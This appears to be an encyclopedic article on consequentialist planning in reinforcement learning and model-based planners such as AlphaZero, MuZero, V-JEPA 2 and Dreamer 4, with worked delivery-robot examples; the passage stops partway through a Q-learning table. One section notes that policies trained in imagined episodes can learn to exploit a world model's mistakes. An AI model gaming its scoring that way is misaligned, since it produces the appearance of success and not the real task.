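# Consequentialist planning in reinforcement learning and model-based planning as sources of agency

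## How outcomes can steer what a system does

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system with a score. The system acts, its surroundings respond, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that it collects more of the score. In model-based planning, the system predicts where each available action would lead and takes one whose predicted results rate well. Many systems do both, but a system can do either alone. Researchers discuss both when they try to explain agency in artificial systems, which is roughly the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of something. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much of that agency comes from planning, and about whether planning gives a system goals that last beyond the current task.

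Much of the disagreement is about how a trained system that reliably brings about an outcome, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel, chooses the right actions. It may predict the results of its actions, repeat what led to good results during training without predicting anything, or copy the choices of someone who knew how to bring about the outcome. An observer who sees only the outcomes usually cannot tell which.

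### The basic terms

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, describes an agent interacting with an environment. At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In current systems it is often a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The survey distinguishes the state of the world from what the agent observes of it. An agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and doors in different places can look the same, so the agent has to keep an internal estimate of where it is.

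An episode is one run of this exchange from start to finish, for instance one game of chess. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite when an interaction could go on for ever, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is called myopic. Discounting by γ also amounts to assuming that the interaction has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

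A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state, if the agent then follows a given policy. A world model is whatever a system uses to predict the results of its actions, whether a programmer wrote it or a network learned it from data. Search means generating candidate actions, or sequences of them, and comparing them before choosing one. Tree search, which branches out from the current state one action at a time, is the best-known form.

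Writers on reinforcement learning commonly say that the agent's goal is to maximise expected return, as *Reinforcement Learning* does. This defines the problem the designers have set. It does not establish how the trained policy works internally, or whether the policy represents the return at all.

### A robot and two parcels

Suppose a delivery robot starts at A. It can go through B to C, where a parcel gives a reward of 4, or through D to E, where a parcel gives a reward of 10. Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward, and the episode ends when the robot reaches a parcel.

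| Route | Reward for the first move | Reward for the second move | Return | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B to C | −1 | −1 + 4 = 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| A to D to E | −1 | −1 + 10 = 9 | 8 | 7.1 |

D is the better first move at any discount factor above 0. With no discounting, the value of standing at D is 9 and at B is 3 under any policy, because the robot has only one way on from either place. The value of standing at A depends on the policy. It is 8 for a robot that always heads for D, 2 for one that always heads for B, and 5 for one that tosses a fair coin.

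The reward for the first move from A is the same either way, and the difference of 6 appears only one step later. So if a robot reliably turns towards D, then, barring luck, some process has carried information about the parcel at E back to the choice at A.

Search at the moment of choice is one such process. The robot has a map that shows the parcels and the penalty for each move. It calculates that going to D yields 8 and going to B yields 2, so it goes to D. The parcel affects the choice through a prediction the robot makes while still at A.

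Outcomes can also steer the robot through training, before it has to choose. Early on, the robot wanders, ending sometimes at C and sometimes at E, and the training procedure strengthens the moves that came before a high return. After enough episodes, the policy outputs "D" at A, or the robot looks up a stored value for each move and takes the higher one. It makes this choice because of parcels from earlier episodes, and it doesn't need to predict anything about today's parcels.

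The robot may also have learned by copying. Its designers may have recorded a courier who always went to E and trained the network to output the courier's move in each state. This robot never received a reward. The parcel influenced the courier, whose recorded moves then shaped the robot. The robot learns the same move whether the courier planned each trip or went to E out of habit. It would also copy bad choices, so if the courier had gone via B to visit a café there, the robot would go via B.

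All three robots behave identically until something changes. Suppose someone swaps the parcels overnight, so that the route by B now returns 8 and the route by D returns 2. The searching robot turns towards B on its next trip only if its map shows the swap. The robot trained by reward keeps going to E, where it collects 2, and changes course only as further training weakens the habit. The copying robot keeps going to E until someone gives it new demonstrations. Real systems often combine these processes, for instance by using values learned from reward to judge the positions a search reaches, so a single behaviour has several explanations.

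### Consequentialism with and without foresight

Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions by their predicted outcomes. Its standard example is a traveller who goes to the airport because being there now leads to being in Oxford tomorrow, not because they like airports. A consequentialist in this sense has to predict or guess the outcomes of different actions, rank those outcomes, search for actions that it predicts will lead to highly ranked ones, and output those actions. The search can run backwards from the goal. To get the parcel to E, the robot needs a move from D to E, and before that a move from A to D, which it can make now.

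A ranking of outcomes is not enough when predictions are uncertain, as Arbital notes in passing. The agent then needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In the parcel example, suppose the parcel at E may already be gone, so the trip there returns either 8 or −2. The agent cannot decide whether to go just by ranking these returns against the certain 2 at C. If the parcel is still there with probability p, the trip to E has an expected return of 10p − 2, which is greater than 2 only when p is above 0.4.

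The same article uses the term "pseudoconsequentialist" for systems that behave in some ways as if they chose by outcomes but have no explicit model or explicit forecasts. A reinforcement-learning system that plays the video game Pong may have no model of what follows from moving the paddle, and may only be repeating behaviour that won before. A rat that has learned a maze may be doing something similar. Natural selection is the largest case. It has no mind and no model of the world, yet it is a fair approximation to say that spiders weave webs because webs catch prey. In each case, a later outcome appears to shape earlier behaviour. This explanation works as long as the environment stays roughly constant, because what worked before will then work again. It fails when the environment changes, as when people began to use birth control. Human genes had gone through selection in a world without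 it, and selection did not adjust at once.

For many purposes, we can explain the Pong player's moves well by the outcomes they lead to, even if it's easy to see the player as a lesser imitation of a real agent.

An observer can usually predict where the paddle will be in half a second by assuming that it will return the ball.

An Arbital article observes that someone watching a much stronger chess player is surer that the player will win than of any particular move. It claims that, as play improves past the human level, descriptions of style ("it tries to control the centre") stop adding anything to "it makes the moves that win". Eric Rogstad doubts this in a comment on the article, because an expert might still be able to tell a daring superhuman program from a defensive one. Both can be right if many positions offer several equally good moves. Being able to predict a system by its outcomes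 is no evidence that it looks ahead, since the prediction works equally well for a player that searches and for one that learned its moves by reward.

The article also suggests that strong enough optimisation tends to produce planners, even when the optimising process has no foresight. Its example is again natural selection, which eventually produced humans. Humans are only one case, though, and natural selection also produced butterflies, which replicate very successfully without planning to. The analogy is a reason to look for planning inside trained systems, but it gives little idea of how often to expect it.

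### Three conditions for planning

Looking for planning in a system requires a definition that does not depend on how its designers built it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The usual definition of planning in reinforcement learning requires a built-in world model, which this network lacks, so that definition would rule out planning before anyone examined the network. The paper instead treats a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. To count as planning, an agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and its plans must influence what it does. From here on, "consequentialist planning" means meeting all three conditions.

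Each condition excludes some systems. A robot that carries the stored itinerary "A, D, E" has a plan, but it evaluates nothing. Another robot computes the best route and shows it on a screen, while a fixed table controls its wheels. It forms and evaluates plans, but they don't affect where it goes. The condition that plans must affect behaviour is causal, so researchers can test it by altering the plan inside the system and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

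The definition is looser than related ones mainly in what it counts as a prediction. Bush and colleagues compare it with classical AI, where planning means searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal state, and with a definition from neuroscience, where planning means selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. All of these definitions involve candidate actions and a judgement of where they lead. The usual definition in reinforcement learning adds that the agent must consult an explicit world model. The three conditions require the agent to predict consequences, but it doesn't have to use an explicit world model to do so.

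The three conditions also cover only planning at the moment of decision. Researchers distinguish this from background planning, in which a system uses a world model during training to improve its policy or value function. For example, a robot might simulate thousands of trips overnight and follow the resulting habit in the morning. It does no planning on its way to D, so under the three conditions it counts the same as a robot that made the thousands of trips for real.

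### Five test cases

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that. If someone opens a window, it still brings the room back to 20 degrees, within the limits of the boiler. This is goal-directed behaviour in a modest sense, because the thermostat keeps reaching the same outcome when circumstances change. But it doesn't predict or plan anything, and it meets none of the three conditions. The engineers who designed it supplied the foresight. A controller would meet all three if it simulated the next few hours of heat loss under several heating schedules and ran the cheapest one that kept the room warm.

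A reflex is simpler still. Natural selection presumably kept the blink because it protects the eye from approaching objects, but it is a fixed response that also occurs when the object is harmless. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, place single nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches at this level and see little agency in them. They treat agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef, and they are willing to call it an agent with a low profile of these capacities. They say the same of a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on and off according to the level of dust. If they are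 right, planning is at most one source of agency among several. But their classification does not show how well a system could perform harder tasks without planning.

The route-finder in a phone clearly forms and evaluates plans, since it generates routes over a map, estimates the time for each and returns the fastest. Whether it meets the third condition depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The phone can't carry out the route by itself, but the phone together with a driver who follows its directions is a planner, and so is a self-driving car with the same software. Arbital raises the same difficulty about "oracles", proposed AI systems that would only answer questions. In many proposals for using an oracle, people ask it for plans and then carry them out, so the oracle and the people together are a planner.

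The route-finder also shows that a system can plan even if it makes predictions only about a narrow domain, in this case roads. A person can predict a chain of effects across several domains. In Arbital's example, a chess move leads to a tournament win, the prize money pays for a rented car, and the person drives the car to the supermarket for milk.

One has to examine the network to tell whether the Pong policy meets the conditions, because its training method doesn't settle the question. If the policy maps each picture of the screen to a paddle movement through learned associations, it fails the first condition and therefore the others. But a network trained purely by reward might have learned to predict the ball's flight and compare possible movements. So Arbital is right to say only that such a player "might not" have an explicit model.

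The last case is a table of answers copied from a planner that solves the parcel problem: at A go to D, at B go to C, at D go to E. The table makes the same choices as the planner but meets none of the conditions. According to Arbital, an AI that imitates a human consequentialist must represent consequentialism somewhere inside itself. The table shows that this is too strong as a general claim, though it becomes more plausible as the number of situations grows. No table covers every chess position, so a network that matches a planner's choices in new positions must be computing them. It could be using search or a very good set of shortcuts, and its behaviour alone does not show which.

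### Moral consequentialism and Bratman's theory of plans

In ethics, consequentialism is the doctrine that an act is right or wrong depending on the value of its consequences. Consequentialist planning is only a way of choosing actions by scoring their predicted outcomes, and the score can measure anything. The paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that ranks futures by the number of paperclips in them, plans this way and has no morality. Someone who thinks lying is wrong whatever the results still plans a train journey by predicting arrival times. A moral consequentialist may recommend following simple rules without calculating consequences, because they think this leads to better results.

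Philosophers of action use "plan" in a closer sense, except that in Michael Bratman's theory a plan is also a commitment. Bratman (2016) describes how partial plans, adopted in advance, settle questions about the future and so shape later thinking about which means to use and which options to rule out. If the robot's owner has decided to fetch the parcel at E tomorrow, the owner still has to work out how to get there, and lending out the van tomorrow is no longer an option. Norms require such plans to be consistent with one another and to have some stability over time, and they require the planner to work out the necessary means. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* rejects the attempt to reduce an intention to a combination of desires and beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits him with stressing the commitment that a desire lacks even when it is the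 strongest.

The three conditions don't require an agent to commit to its plan. A chess program that computes a plan, plays the first move, discards the rest and starts again still counts as planning. For Bratman, much of a plan's usefulness comes from not having to start again. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches the reasoning component of an artificial agent with limited time and computing power. A major role of the agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning it has to do.

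*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, draws on reinforcement learning to argue against this picture. It disputes Bratman's claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it switches the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. It argues instead that planning is the simulation of future decisions and their outcomes in a model of the environment. On that view, deliberation happens within planning, and the agent selects ends and means together. The evidence comes from two-stage tasks, where the first choice affects the probability of each set of options coming next. The abstract argues that if changing those probabilities, or the rewards at the second stage, alters the first choice, then the agent is simulating the whole sequence.

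The parcel example supports part of this critique. If the penalty for each move on the way to E rises from 1 to 5, that route returns 0 and the other returns 2, so C becomes the better destination. The robot therefore can't sensibly choose the parcel at E before considering the route. But the critique is weaker against the idea of commitment. People consider the drawbacks of the means when they choose an end, but this doesn't show that they reopen the choice at every later step. A robot with two routes can easily recompute everything after each move, but a traveller with hundreds of possible flights and hotels can't. Once the tickets are booked, keeping to a settled plan saves the traveller a lot of work, even if the fares helped determine the destination.

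## Planning with a model: choosing actions by predicted outcomes

The robot with two parcels can compare every route it has, but a chess program has too many possible futures to compare, because each position allows a few dozen moves and each of those allows a few dozen replies. The program can examine only a tiny fraction of these futures, so it needs a way to choose which ones.

### Tree search in AlphaZero

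AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures from the current position by running many short simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Select: starting from the current position, the program picks one move after another by a fixed rule until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
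2. Expand: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluate: it estimates how good the new position is.
4. Back up: it carries the estimate back along the path and updates the average value of each move on the way.

In the general method summarised in *Minibal* (2026), the program evaluates a position with a randomised playout, a simulated continuation of the game. AlphaZero instead uses a neural network, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the move probabilities control how broad the search tree becomes, and the estimate of the result controls how deep it has to go.

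The selection rule decides where the next simulation goes. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) gives it in this form. From each position, take the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have taken action a from this position. P(a) is the prior, the probability the network gave the action before any search. n(a) is the number of times the search has taken the action here, N is the total of these counts over all actions, and c is a constant that sets the weight given to exploration. The second term is large for actions that have a high prior and that the search has rarely taken. It shrinks each time the search takes the action, and grows slowly while the search takes others.

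Suppose the delivery robot uses this rule at A, and its network wrongly favours B, giving it a prior of 0.8 and D a prior of 0.2. Suppose also that c is 1 and that returns are divided by 10, so a trip through B is worth 0.2 and a trip through D is worth 0.8. An untried action has a value of 0. N starts at 1, counting the visit that added A to the tree, because otherwise both scores would be 0 at the first step. We also assume that the network's estimates of the positions after A are accurate.

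| Simulation (= N) | n(B) | n(D) | Score of B | Score of D | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.35 | B |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.45 | B |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.49 | B |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | D |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.08 | D |

The first six simulations go to B and the seventh goes to D. That one simulation raises D's average value from 0 to 0.8, and the search then keeps selecting D until simulation 32, when it selects B again. After 50 simulations, 42 have gone to D and 8 to B.

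AlphaZero picks its real move by these visit counts, which lag behind the values. If the search stopped after seven simulations, B would still lead by six visits to one, although the search had already found the better route. D takes the lead only at simulation 13. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* identifies this lag as one reason AlphaZero does badly when it can run only a few simulations.

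The prior also matters a great deal. If the network had given D a probability of 0.01, the search would not have tried it until simulation 582 of the 800 that AlphaZero runs per move. The same paper shows that the visit counts approximate a compromise between choosing high-valued actions and staying close to the prior. With two actions and c = 1, the weight on the prior is √N / (2 + N), which is about 0.26 after 10 visits, 0.10 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. So the prior has less influence as the search goes on, but a short search mostly repeats it.

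Search also improves the network. AlphaZero plays games against itself, and after each one the training procedure shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's visit proportions and its value estimates towards the game's actual result. In the parcel example, the prior for D would move from 0.2 towards 0.84, and the next search would try D almost at once. Silver and colleagues started with a random network and gave the program only the rules. In a 100-game match, the trained program lost no games to Stockfish, then a champion chess program, while examining 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The two ran on different hardware, but AlphaZero clearly chose better candidates to evaluate.

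### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's model of chess is exact because programmers supplied the rules. Its search uses them to list the legal moves, work out the position after each one and recognise the end of the game. Nobody can write down such rules for most of the world, or even for a video game that the program sees only as an image. DeepMind's MuZero therefore learns its model, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*.

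MuZero's model has three parts. One turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The last takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value. The search works much as it does in AlphaZero, except that it uses the model to move from one hidden state to the next instead of using a simulator.

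Training takes a stretch of real play, encodes its first observation and runs the model forward for five steps, using the actions that MuZero took. It then adjusts all three parts together so that the predicted rewards match the observed ones, the predicted values match the returns, and the predicted policies match the visit proportions from search. Nothing in this training compares the hidden state with the real state of the game, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". In the parcel example, the model would have to predict a reward of −1 and then 9 for going through D to E, but its hidden states could leave out everything else about the parcels, the streets and the weather.

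MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in Go, chess and shogi without being given their rules. It also set a new record on 57 Atari games, beating the previous best system, which learned from reward without a model, on 42 of them. Longer search helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving as search time rose from 0.1 seconds, as in training, to 10 seconds. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues take this to mean that the network had learned most of what search could add.

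### Refining sequences of movements

Tree search works well when there are few moves to choose from. A robot arm's movements vary continuously in distance and direction, so a planner for it usually samples whole sequences of movements and refines the better ones. The cross-entropy method is a common way to do this.

Suppose a gripper has to move 9 cm to the right. The planner draws five movements at random, of −4, 1, 3, 7 and 12 cm, and its model predicts where each would end. The 7 and 12 cm movements end closest to the target, so the planner draws its next movements around their average of 9.5 cm, with a narrower spread. After a few more rounds, the movements it draws are close to 9 cm. Real planners do the same with sequences of many movements in several dimensions. They typically carry out only the first movement, observe the result and plan again, which is called model predictive control.

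Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used this method on real robot arms in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict representations of the hidden parts of a clip. A representation is an array of numbers that the network computes from the image. Because the network predicts these numbers rather than the image itself, it can track a moving object without predicting every blade of grass behind it. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm to predict how a given movement changes the representation. The robot video included no rewards and no labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

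To give the arm a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner searches for the movements a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where s is the arm's current position, z is the representation of the current camera image, P(…) is the predicted representation after T movements, and z_goal is the representation of the goal picture. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two arrays. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm reached target positions to within 4 cm, and it could also grasp objects and put them elsewhere. For the longer tasks, however, people also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages: the object in the gripper, then the object near its destination. They also fixed how many steps the planner would spend on each picture. The planner worked out movements, and people worked out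 the order of the stages.

V-JEPA 2 builds on a 2022 proposal by Yann LeCun, who also worked on V-JEPA 2. In LeCun's design, a world model predicts the results of actions, a cost function scores those results, and an actor searches for actions with a low predicted cost. A configurator adjusts the cost function to the task. For the world model, LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts representations in the way just described.

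Work on these planners has since focused largely on reducing the computation they need and making them more reliable. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out that V-JEPA 2 has to refine its action sequences afresh while the robot waits. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model directly from images in a few hours on one graphics processor. They report that it plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks and remains competitive with them on simulated control tasks. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the planning results of earlier JEPA models as promising but still limited.

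### Training a policy in imagined episodes

The Dreamer systems use world models for background planning, so the policy trains on imagined episodes and doesn't search when it acts. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that one of them, DayDreamer, learned on physical robots.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned to play the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. In the first of three training phases, the system learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. In the second, it learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards, which the researchers defined as completing one of 20 tasks, such as crafting a tool.

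In the last phase, the system trained the policy on episodes simulated by the world model. Each episode started from a moment in the recordings. The policy chose actions, and the world model predicted what would follow. The reward predictor scored the episode, and a value function estimated the rewards that would come after it ended. Training then made the policy more likely to choose actions that had turned out better than the value function predicted, and less likely to choose those that had turned out worse.

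Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each starting with no items in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds after learning from recordings alone. A large vision-language model trained only to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Imagined practice helped most on the harder items.

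It's less clear how much of the long-range planning was Dreamer 4's own. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond. The agent's discount factor was 0.997, which halves the value of a reward for every 231 or so actions of delay, or under 12 seconds of play. At the start of the game, a diamond 20 minutes away would be worth almost nothing. The researchers therefore gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks that led up to the diamond, much as pictures of intermediate stages guided V-JEPA 2's arm through pick-and-place.

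People playing inside the world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

### What search contributed to MuZero

Dreamer 4 plans only during training, and V-JEPA 2's planner searches only when the robot arm has to act. MuZero searches at both times, so an experimenter can switch off one use of search and measure how much performance drops, as Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) did in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. MuZero uses search to produce the targets its policy is trained towards, to pick actions during training (which determines what experience it learns from), and to pick actions in the final test.

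The eight tasks were two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies. Variants that did not use search to compute training targets looked only one step ahead with the model, and variants that did not use search to choose actions followed the policy network. In the scores below, 0% is the performance of an untrained policy and 100% that of full MuZero.

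| Variant | Search for training targets | Search for actions in training | Search for actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | no | no | no | 46.7% |
| Learn | yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| Data | no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

Better targets and better experience each add about 20 points, and together they add almost 44. Searching during the test adds less than 10 more. These figures are medians, and search during the test was crucial for some tasks, such as Go and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum). The experiment added test-time search only to agents whose policies had already learned from search, and a weaker policy might have gained more from it. Even so, an agent that didn't search during the test reached nine-tenths of the full score. It then resembles the robot that simulates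 its trips overnight and follows a habit in the morning, unless its network has learned to plan internally without an explicit search.

The search that helped training could be shallow, and looking only two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. More search did not always help. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per move, their median score was 4.7 points lower than with their usual number.

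Planners can in principle respond to a new situation without retraining, as the searching robot does once its map shows the swapped parcels. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pac-Man mazes and then testing them on new ones. With MuZero's learned model, extra search improved performance very slightly, but beyond 125 simulations performance dropped sharply. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but agents using the simulator still scored far below those trained directly on the new mazes. The robot has only two routes to check, but a search too large to complete relies on the policy and value function to guide it, and these had been trained only on the old mazes.

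These results come from one algorithm, mostly in fully visible and predictable environments, so they may understate what search can do elsewhere when choosing an action.

### Where the goal sits

MuZero would choose a route in the parcel task using the rewards its model predicts, not the rewards the task's designers wrote down. Its search adds up the predicted rewards along a route, then adds the value function's estimate of the return from the point where the search stops. Suppose the value function wrongly puts the return from B at 20 instead of 3. A search that looks one step ahead calculates −1 + 20 = 19 for the route through B and sends the robot there. A search that looks two steps ahead predicts the arrival at C, calculates 2 for the same route, and sends the robot to D. A deeper search depends less on the value function and more on the model and its predicted rewards.

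V-JEPA 2 takes a picture as its goal, so someone who swaps the picture redirects the robot arm the next time it plans, without any training. Dreamer 4 takes a code for the current task as an input, but its predicted rewards and values shaped the policy during training and are not used when it acts. In LeCun's design, the configurator can change the cost function from task to task. Such a system chooses each action to minimise some cost, but it need not minimise the same cost throughout. So knowing that a system plans does not tell us how long any of its goals last, or whether it would pursue them as ruthlessly as some writers on AI safety expect.

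### How search finds errors

A planner picks the action with the highest predicted score, which may be high because the action is good or because the prediction is wrong. Suppose a robot compares routes that all have a true return of 2, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 3.5 among 10 routes, 4.5 among 100, and 5.2 among 1,000. The robot still gets a return of 2 whichever route it picks, so comparing more routes only increases its overestimate.

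Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *CriticJEPA*, using a simulated ant-like robot navigating a maze. They studied an existing planner that starts from random movements and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. They reset the simulator to the same state for each plan to compare its predicted and actual results. The actual error at the end of the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 adjustments, but was 23.4 after 90. The gap between actual and predicted error grew from 8.6 to 16.7, so the predicted error must have fallen from about 16.7 to 6.7. After the first few adjustments, the planner was mostly finding movements that the model wrongly predicted would end closer to the goal.

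The model could still rank movements that the robot had made in recorded runs moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41 between its ranking and the actual results. For plans from the long search, the correlation was −0.03, no better than chance. Plans that survive the same search may be hard to tell apart anyway, but the model's predictions were also too optimistic by 17.4 for these plans, compared with 1.9 for the recorded movements. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to propose movements like those in the recordings but aimed at the current goal, and used the model only to choose among the proposals. Choosing from 100 proposals, without any adjustment, reduced the actual error to 20.2.

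Errors in the value function can cause the same problem, even when the model is perfect. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents an exact simulator and replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action regardless of the policy prior, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, which has five actions, trying each action once and taking the one with the highest estimated value did much worse than following the policy without any search. They attribute this to the value function having learned mainly from states the policy visits, which made its estimates least reliable for actions the policy would avoid.

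The measure of success can also be faulty. Success in moving an object often depends on its position and orientation, but Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that the distance between two representations may not reflect how close the object is to where it should be. If the representation barely distinguishes an upright cup from an upside-down one, a plan that leaves the cup upside down can score as well as one that leaves it upright. Carrying out the plan exposes a wrong prediction, because the robot ends up somewhere other than the model predicted, but it does not expose a faulty measure of success, because the upside-down cup still scores well.

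A policy trained in imagined episodes can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as *Physical AI* warns, and errors build up over long imagined runs. Dreamer 4's training therefore penalises the policy for straying too far from the players it imitates. V-JEPA 2's planner limits each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in its training data. In MuZero, the prior keeps the search near actions the policy already favours. These planners work partly because their designers limit how far they can optimise the score.

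AlphaZero can explore more freely than a system that learns only from recordings, because it keeps playing and learns from the results. If its search leads it toward a position it overrates, it plays into that position and loses, and training lowers the estimate.

### Inspecting an explicit planner

Some people who work on AI alignment argue that explicit planners are easier to interpret than policies trained by reward alone, because a planner's choice has a clear cause. It takes the action whose predicted result scores best. An engineer could read the robot's search tree and see that it chose D because the predicted score was 8 there and 2 at B. With an ordinary policy network, the engineer would see only a large array of numbers that produced the output "D".

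AlphaZero's search tree partly explains its choice of move. The tree contains real chess positions that a player can look at, along with their visit counts and values. But it does not show why the network valued a position as it did or gave a move a high prior, so it explains less of the choice when the network contributes more. In the parcel example, the prior alone sent the first six simulations to B.

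MuZero is harder to inspect because training never required its hidden states to describe the game. An engineer can read the predicted rewards and values, but not the predicted situation. This may be avoidable with little loss of performance. Hamrick and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero whose hidden states had to contain enough information to reconstruct the observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, and its behaviour was much the same.

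JEPA models are not trained to be readable either, but researchers have had some success reading them with probes, which are simple formulas fitted to extract one quantity from a network's internal numbers. Maes and colleagues found physical quantities in LeWorldModel's representations this way. Liu and colleagues used a probe to translate the ant robot's high-level subgoals into places in the maze, and it recovered positions almost perfectly on real images. They then examined tasks that the planner sometimes solved and sometimes failed, depending on its random starting point. In failed runs, 14.3% of the subgoals lay close to a wall and 2.3% lay inside one, compared with 7.1% and 0.9% in successful runs. An engineer watching these subgoals could have seen part of the problem before the robot moved. The same check would be hard to run on a policy that never produces a subgoal.

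The argument also assumes that the model and the part that chooses actions stay separate during training. Otherwise the model's "predictions" could start to carry information about what the system will do, and would no longer be plain forecasts. Dreamer 4 enforces this separation by letting predictions depend on actions but not on the task, and by keeping the world model fixed while the policy practises. Researchers can turn the imagined episodes back into video, but these videos show only what the policy practised on. The finished agent makes no forecasts when it plays a real game, so there are none to inspect.

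## Learning from reward without a model

Model-free reinforcement learning adjusts stored values, or the policy itself, using only the robot's moves and the rewards that followed. To make the robot turn towards D, training has to carry information about the parcel at E back to A. Q-learning does this through a chain of stored estimates, while policy-gradient methods credit each move with the return that followed.

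### Q-learning

Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions after that. It corrects the estimate after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the move and s′ is the new state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and counts as 0 if the episode has ended. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the target and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the target.

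Suppose all the values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and the robot's designers send it through D several times.

| Trips completed | Value of choosing D at A | Value of choosing E at D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 7.88 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 8.44 |

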